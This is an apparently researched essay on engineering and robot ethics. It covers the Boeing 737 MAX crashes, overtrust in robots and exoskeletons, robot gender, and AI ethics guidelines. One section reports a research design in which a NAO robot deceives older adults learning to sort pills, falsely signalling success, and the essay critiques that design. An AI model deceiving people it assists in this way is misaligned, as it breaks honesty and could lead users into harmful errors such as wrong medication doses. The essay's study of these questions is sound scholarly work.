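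By late 2026, driverless taxis had been carrying passengers in several American cities for years, so these predictions could be compared with a record. Waymo, which grew out of Google, has found in its own analyses that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, so the messy traffic of the second scenario has not prevented a good safety record. But in 2023, San Francisco officials complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines and emergency crews. Borenstein and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind, since it involved public services as well as the car. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, likewise argue that success in the near future depends on how the cars cope with human drivers.

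### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. In *The Boeing 737 MAX*, Herkert, Borenstein and Miller (2020) used government reports and journalism to examine what the engineers involved owed the public.

The causes go back to 2010, when Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger new engines higher and farther forward. This changed the plane's aerodynamics so that in some conditions its nose could rise too far and cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to address this.

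MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the angle was too steep, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to force the nose down. In both crashes the sensor failed and wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down, and did so again after the pilots tried to recover. On the Lion Air flight this happened 26 times in ten minutes. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. A warning light for disagreement between the two sensors worked only with an optional package that neither airline had bought.

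In a 2015 email, a Boeing engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor. In 2016 the company's chief technical pilot wrote that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing, which was certifying 96 percent of its own work by 2018. In its safety analysis, Boeing underestimated how far MCAS could move the tail, ignored that the system could activate repeatedly, and rated a failure as less dangerous than it was. It also made MCAS more powerful without properly updating the analysis or telling the FAA.

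After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for pilots, but the FAA let the plane keep flying. In December 2018 the agency estimated that fifteen more planes would crash over the fleet's 45-year life if nobody fixed the problem. It did not make the estimate public for another year. The Ethiopian pilots followed Boeing's new checklist, according to the preliminary investigation, and still could not control the plane.

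Herkert and colleagues conclude that Boeing failed in its duty to protect the public, and that the design errors seem to clearly violate engineering codes, which put public safety above cost and schedule. They argue that, at a minimum, Boeing had to tell airlines and pilots about MCAS. They also criticize Boeing for using software to cover up a hardware problem without a backup for a part that was likely to fail. Martin Peterson had reached a similar but more tentative view in *The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters* (Blog of the APA, 2019), and thought that Boeing may also have violated informed consent and the precautionary principle.

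The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche blamed the pilots more than the plane. He argued that better-trained crews would have recognized a version of a familiar problem, a stabilizer moving on its own, and recovered. Herkert and colleagues quote a reply from Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. He had tried both emergencies in a simulator and found that each first looked like a problem with unreliable speed and altitude readings, which hid the real cause. Poor training may have contributed, but he did not think it excused the design. The Indonesian investigation put some blame on the pilots and maintenance crews, but most on Boeing and the FAA.

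Another defense is that too many people made the decisions for anyone to be fairly blamed, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Herkert and colleagues accept that responsibility is hard to divide, but argue that a competent engineer should have recognized some decisions as wrong even without full information. They name three that arguably reflect fundamental errors of engineering judgment: moving the engines, using MCAS to mask the resulting instability, and relying on one sensor.

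Dekker, Layson and Woods (2022), in *Repentance as Rebuke*, give a reason for caution about that claim, emphasizing that engineers who work on complex systems face ambiguity, uncertain judgments and unclear test results. The danger of a single sensor is much easier to see after two crashes. Still, the 2015 email shows that at least one engineer saw it in time.

Elaine Englehardt, Patricia Werhane and Lisa Newton put more weight on the organization in *Leadership, Engineering and Ethical Clashes at Boeing* (2021). They argue that disasters like this one can come from complex organizational circumstances without deliberate wrongdoing, and look for "ethical blind spots" in the company. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Boeing 737 MAX*, also examine failures of organization, leadership and culture. Herkert and colleagues agree that the company mattered, but they still hold individual engineers to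 their professional duties. They describe how executives from McDonnell Douglas replaced many engineers in top management after it merged with Boeing in 1997, and how Boeing moved its headquarters away from its engineers in Seattle.

Asking engineers for more courage won't help if a blind spot keeps them from seeing the danger. Engineers who see it but stay quiet, or who speak up and get no response, need courage and a manager who will listen. The warnings from 2015 and 2016 suggest that Boeing had at least some of this second problem.

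Herkert and colleagues want companies to respond seriously to anonymous complaints, and they note that Boeing's lead engineers now report mainly to the chief engineer instead of business managers. They want professional societies to enforce their codes and support engineers who act on them, and universities to teach moral courage, the willingness to act on one's convictions. In a review of 26 ethics programs for engineers, only 27 percent had a goal of this kind. Yet one of their own comparisons shows that courage is not always enough. Roger Boisjoly warned his managers about the space shuttle *Challenger* six months before it exploded and argued against the launch the night before, but it went ahead.

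### What arguments and single cases can establish

An argument can show what follows from its premises and reveal a conflict between two things someone wants, but it can't establish the facts it depends on. For example, an experiment is needed to find out whether a robot's disappointed look makes a child more generous or only makes the child avoid the robot. Borenstein and Arkin call for such studies.

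The Pinto case alone disproves the claim that a car is safe if it meets the safety standards of its time. But ethicists choose cases like the Pinto and the 737 MAX because they ended badly, and rarely study projects in which an engineer objected and a manager fixed the fault. Without that comparison, nobody can tell from these cases how often warnings are ignored, or whether the reforms that Herkert and colleagues recommend would prevent another crash.

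## Surveys and experiments on trust, bias and robot morality

### Overtrust and how to reduce it

In September 2018, Alan Wagner, Borenstein and Ayanna Howard published a column for computer scientists on overtrust, which they defined as underestimating the chance that a robot will fail, the harm if it does, or both. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues quote this definition in *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda that grew out of a 2020 workshop.

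Suppose a parent is deciding whether to let a child climb stairs in a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that straps to the body and helps the wearer move. The numbers here are invented. A fall would break the child's leg, which counts as 100 points of harm, and the true chance of a fall is 2 percent, so the expected harm is 2 points. The parent thinks the climb is worth 1 point to the child, and would refuse if they knew the right figures.

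| The parent's belief | Chance of a fall | Harm from a fall | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 100 | 2 | Refuse |
| Chance too low | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2 | Allow |
| Harm too low | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | Allow |
| Both too low | 0.2% | 10 | 0.02 | Allow |

Either mistake alone can change the decision, but each needs a different correction. Telling parents how often the device fails won't help a parent who already knows the failure rate but expects only a bruise. The definition also makes overtrust hard to prove, because a parent who knows the true figures and still allows the climb is taking a risk rather than overtrusting. Researchers therefore have to know what people believed as well as what they did.

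The column covers healthcare robots for children, emergencies and self-driving cars. Its main evidence on emergencies comes from an earlier experiment by Howard, Wagner and colleagues that did not involve Borenstein. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, making more or less obvious mistakes on the way. While the participant completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with smoke, which set off the fire alarms. The robot then pointed away from both the route the participant had taken to the room and the exit marked by a standard sign. Ninety-five percent of participants followed its directions or stayed beside it. Some followed it even though a researcher had told them earlier that it was broken.

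This observed behavior is stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. There is also some evidence about participants' beliefs, since most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. But the 95 percent includes people who only stood by the robot, and participants in a university study may have doubted that the researchers would let them come to harm.

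In an experiment by Booth and colleagues, a robot waited at a locked dormitory door and asked people to let it in. Groups did so about 70 percent of the time, and individuals about 80 percent when it was carrying food. Fifteen people suspected the robot might be a bomb, and thirteen of them let it in anyway. Those thirteen had thought of the danger, so politeness may explain their behavior as well as overtrust does.

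Trust ratings can also be poor predictors of what people do. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and made strange requests. Participants rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they did most of what it asked, even when that meant damaging property or giving away information.

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard discussed Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to stay alert. Attention drifts when there is little to do, and people had posted videos of themselves in the back seat while the car drove at highway speed. In at least one fatal crash, the system failed to recognize another vehicle and the car hit it at full speed. The videos show that some drivers took extreme risks, but not how many did. The driverless taxis that came later raise a different problem, since their passengers aren't supposed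 to supervise the car.

One remedy in the column is for designers to avoid human-like features that lead people to expect human-like responses. A robot could also check whether its user is distracted or is a child, and respond accordingly. A car could warn its driver that a difficult left turn is coming and suggest switching the autopilot off. Makers could also teach users how a robot is likely to fail. This information may not be enough, since some people in the evacuation experiment followed a robot after hearing that it was broken. A warning probably works better if it comes at the moment of danger and tells the person what to do instead.

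### Parents, clinicians and exoskeletons

Howard raised these concerns in a keynote at a human-robot interaction conference. The abstract, in Robohub's *HRI 2020 Keynote* (2020), describes overtrust as especially troubling in healthcare, where human judgment should sometimes still have priority. The group's evidence on healthcare comes from two surveys about exoskeletons for children.

Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, asked parents what risks they would accept while their child was wearing such a robot. They advertised the survey in Facebook groups on assistive technology, special education and children with special needs, and collected responses on January 18 and 19, 2017. After screening, they had 97 parents of children with a movement disability. The children's average age was just under nine.

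The main question was how much the parents would trust their child "to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs," in an exoskeleton. About 53 percent would typically trust the child, and 9 percent would do so completely. Another 22 percent had some concern but would still trust the child, and 16 percent were somewhat or very concerned. At the time, exoskeletons could provide only limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions, and one manufacturer warned against using its devices on stairs.

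The parents also said what they thought their child would try to do in the device. Eighty-three chose walking, 59 running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping. Borenstein and colleagues point out that 102 of these 185 answers, or 55 percent, were for activities that the devices weren't designed for or that would put the child at significant risk. But parents who expect their child to climb don't necessarily approve of it, and they may watch the child more closely as a result.

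The survey doesn't establish that most parents overtrust exoskeletons, although researchers have since cited it as evidence that they do. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the main question is more directly about trust in the child than in the machine. They suggest that parents may accept greater risks when they think of the child and the machine together. However, they didn't ask the same question about the child without an exoskeleton, which would have been necessary to show this.

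Another problem is that some answers may not have come from the parents Borenstein and colleagues wanted to reach. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, about two-thirds had a master's or other advanced degree, and 75 percent said their child had already used an exoskeleton, although the devices were expensive and hard to get. The researchers had expected recruitment to take weeks and were surprised when it took two days. They thought online parent networks might explain the speed, but they couldn't rule out that someone had answered more than once.

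About 14 percent of the parents thought the device should protect the child in a risky situation by stopping. If it stopped while the child was climbing, it could make the child fall.

Borenstein, H. P. Mahajan, Wagner and Howard then surveyed clinicians and compared them with these parents in *Trust and Pediatric Exoskeletons* (2020). They recruited through a children's hospital system in Atlanta, a professional academy and Facebook between October and December 2017, and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Of the 98 people who opened the survey, 20 skipped or failed an attention-check question, which left 78.

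The clinicians were much more worried. About 57 percent were somewhat or very concerned that a child would not use the device safely outside the clinic, and fewer than 8 percent trusted the child somewhat or completely. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most trust, the parents averaged 3.5 and the clinicians 2.4, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gap was between people who had experience with exoskeletons:

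| Experience with exoskeletons | Parents' average trust | Clinicians' average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.77 (72 people) | 2.50 (20 people) |
| No | 2.85 (24 people) | 2.33 (58 people) |

Among people without experience, parents and clinicians did not differ significantly. Parents whose child had used an exoskeleton trusted the child more than other parents did, while experience made no significant difference among clinicians. Parents who were more confident to begin with may have been more willing to let their child try an exoskeleton, and a parent who has watched a child use one safely may have good reason for trust, so the result does not show that using the device makes parents overconfident.

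The two groups also answered different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Parents considered their own child in a risky situation such as climbing stairs, while clinicians considered whether children in general would use the device safely outside the clinic, and a clinician has to allow for the least careful patient. Still, about 62 percent of clinicians expected a child to try climbing, compared with 28 percent of parents.

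Borenstein and his co-authors recommend training parents before a child starts to use an exoskeleton and certifying clinicians who prescribe one. The training could let both groups see the device fail under controlled conditions. This would address both of the mistakes that define overtrust, since people would learn how the device fails and how bad the result can be.

Later research with families suggests that trust depends on the task and on who provides the technology. In *Between Hope and Skepticism*, parents of chronically ill children accepted AI for reminders and alerts but wanted a clinician to make serious decisions. Their caution partly contrasts with the overtrust reported among parents in 2017. *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* found that some caregivers' trust in hospital staff extended almost automatically to the robot. This suggests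 that overtrust could still arise, because a parent may assume that a hospital wouldn't hand over an unsafe device.

Both studies, like the exoskeleton surveys, record what caregivers said. A parent who insists that a doctor must decide may still follow a machine's advice at night when no doctor is available. To learn whether parents do this, researchers would have to observe families using a device that sometimes gives bad advice, with safeguards against harm.

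### Robot gender

Designers often give a humanoid robot a male or female name, voice or body to make people more comfortable with it. The overtrust column warned about human-like features such as these, and gendering a robot could also reinforce stereotypes about who does which job. In *Why Should We Gender?* (2020), De'Aira Bryant, Borenstein and Howard tested whether a robot's gender affects trust. They compared male, female and gender-neutral robots and asked people how far they would trust the robot to do various jobs.

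They found no significant difference in trust between the versions. How competent people thought the robot was at a job predicted their trust better than the robot's gender or their own. This is partly expected, since someone who thinks a robot is bad at a job has reason not to trust it with that job. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that gender has no effect, because a small effect can go undetected.

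The finding weakens one argument for giving robots a gender. If people trust a gender-neutral robot as much, designers can avoid the stereotype with little downside. Grassini (2026) discusses gender-neutral robots as a possible way to reduce stereotypes. The paper cites research that found no difference in trust, but also studies in which people judged robots differently by gender, so the question remains open. Bryant, Borenstein and Howard measured people's opinions of robots, so their result doesn't show whether people would follow instructions from a male and a female robot equally often.

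### When a robot may deceive

Borenstein's project with Ronald Arkin and Wagner concerned how robots should treat people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) sets out a plan for robots that could handle conflicts between ethical theories. The researchers chose deception as the test case because the theories can disagree about a well-meant lie.

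In one scenario, an older adult is learning to sort pills into an organizer. Sorting is difficult for people with memory problems, and someone who gets frustrated may give up. The trainer can give an accurate assessment or offer false encouragement. In the other scenario, someone playing a board game with a child faces the same choice. False encouragement would do the child little harm, but an older adult who wrongly believes they have learned to sort pills may take the wrong dose.

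*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes two sets of opinions that the team collected. In January 2020 they got 100 responses from adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These responses represent folk morality, the moral judgments that ordinary people give in surveys. In February they invited 30 ethics experts and received 22 valid responses.

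The experts didn't simply give their own opinions. They applied five theories to each scenario:

- Utilitarianism judges an action by its effect on everyone's welfare.
- Kantian ethics holds that people have duties, including a duty not to treat others merely as means.
- Social justice theory is Rawls's account of justice, which Borenstein and Arkin had also used in their work on nudges.
- The ethics of care emphasizes relationships and the needs of the people in them.
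- Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do.

Chen and colleagues report that the ordinary adults were cautious about deception in the pill-sorting task when the learner was performing badly. The experts were also cautious, whether they applied utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care or virtue ethics. A designer therefore doesn't have to decide which of those theories is right before building a robot that is reluctant to lie about medicine. An earlier questionnaire by Kantwon Rogers and Howard had found that most people accepted deception by a robot if it benefited them, even though it reduced their trust. The two results are compatible because a lie that leads to a medication error doesn't benefit the person who hears it.

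The robot uses the survey answers through case-based reasoning, a method in which a system handles a new situation by finding a similar one that it has on file. The design works in four steps:

1. The researchers choose an ethical theory, or folk morality, in advance.
2. The robot records whether the learner's performance is acceptable or poor, and whether the learner is calm or frustrated. This gives four possible situations.
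3. It finds the closest case on file for the chosen theory. Each case includes probabilities for telling the truth and for deceiving, which the researchers derived from the survey.
4. It picks an action at random according to those probabilities, then a gesture to go with it.

In the team's example, a calm older adult who is doing acceptably makes a mistake. The robot, a small humanoid called NAO, consults the utilitarian case and happens to select deception, so it makes a happy gesture as though the answer were right.

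The random choice is hard to justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 people chose truth in a particular case, so the robot tells the truth 70 percent of the time and deceives learners the other 30 percent. None of those people recommended lying at random, and a robot that followed the majority would always be honest. Choosing at random treats a moral disagreement like a choice of gestures, where variety makes the robot less repetitive.

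The two yes-or-no measures also leave out facts that matter, so confusing two vitamins could count as the same situation as doubling a dose of heart medicine. Chen and colleagues say they can add more measures, though they would then need more survey data.

Emotions play a smaller part in this version than in the original plan, because the researchers pick the theory beforehand and describe moral emotions as an extension. They were still building the system and planned to test it with people. The surveys record what people say a trainer should do, so they don't show how an older adult would react after discovering that a robot had lied.

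The surveys also described humans interacting with other humans, and the team later acknowledged that the answers may not apply to robots. A false "well done" from a daughter may express affection, but from a machine that the learner relies on to be accurate, it could make the learner underestimate the chance of an error, which is the mistake Wagner, Borenstein and Howard warned about.

### Doubts about ethical robots

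In *A Metaethical Reflection* (2022), Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner question their own project by asking whether it is ethical to try to build ethical robots at all. They distinguish several meanings of "programming ethics". It can mean making a factory robot avoid hitting people or a car obey the speed limit. They mainly discuss the much more ambitious goals of making a robot reason morally as a human does or follow the norms of human relationships.

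Their first argument in favor is that nobody can supervise every robot all the time. A robot in a nursing home, for example, may need to recognize that a resident is in danger or lonely, as well as avoid collisions. Trying to build such a robot might also teach people something about their own moral thinking.

They object that people disagree about what is right even within one culture. Strict and lenient parents, for example, would want a robot to treat the same child differently. Even if everyone agreed, engineers might not be able to reproduce moral reasoning, and they would have to learn by trial and error on real people. A robot that behaves well in the laboratory may not do so elsewhere, and its values may become outdated as society changes.

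They also worry about how a successful robot would affect its users. People might defer to the machine instead of thinking through moral questions, or come to prefer its company to that of other people. This connects the project with the work on overtrust, because people could be especially prone to overtrust a robot with a reputation for being ethical. The robot might also be a technical fix that distracts from the real problem. For example, a robot companion may make a nursing home's staff shortage easier to tolerate.

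They conclude that programming robots to follow formal laws and codes may be justifiable, but that there are too many unsolved problems to deploy a robot that tries to reason like a human. They recommend involving a wider range of people, including people with disabilities, in decisions about design and use. The research is still useful, since people can study these problems with a laboratory system without deploying it in a nursing home. But because the problems remain unsolved, the survey results should not be treated as instructions for building a product.

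### What organizations write about AI ethics

In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) reviewed 112 documents on AI ethics from 25 countries, dating from 2016 to mid-2019. Governments and international bodies had produced 54, nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) 32, and private organizations, mostly companies, 26. Two researchers read each document and scored how fully it covered 25 topics. Public documents covered 16.6 topics on average, NGO documents 15.5 and private ones 12. Private organizations also consulted fewer outsiders and discussed the law in less detail. Their documents averaged 14 pages, compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs, which may explain part of the difference. All three groups emphasized social responsibility, transparency, fairness, privacy and safety, and paid little attention to psychological effects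 or relationships between humans and robots, the subjects of much of Borenstein's other work. The review included only documents available in English and did not measure how the organizations behaved.
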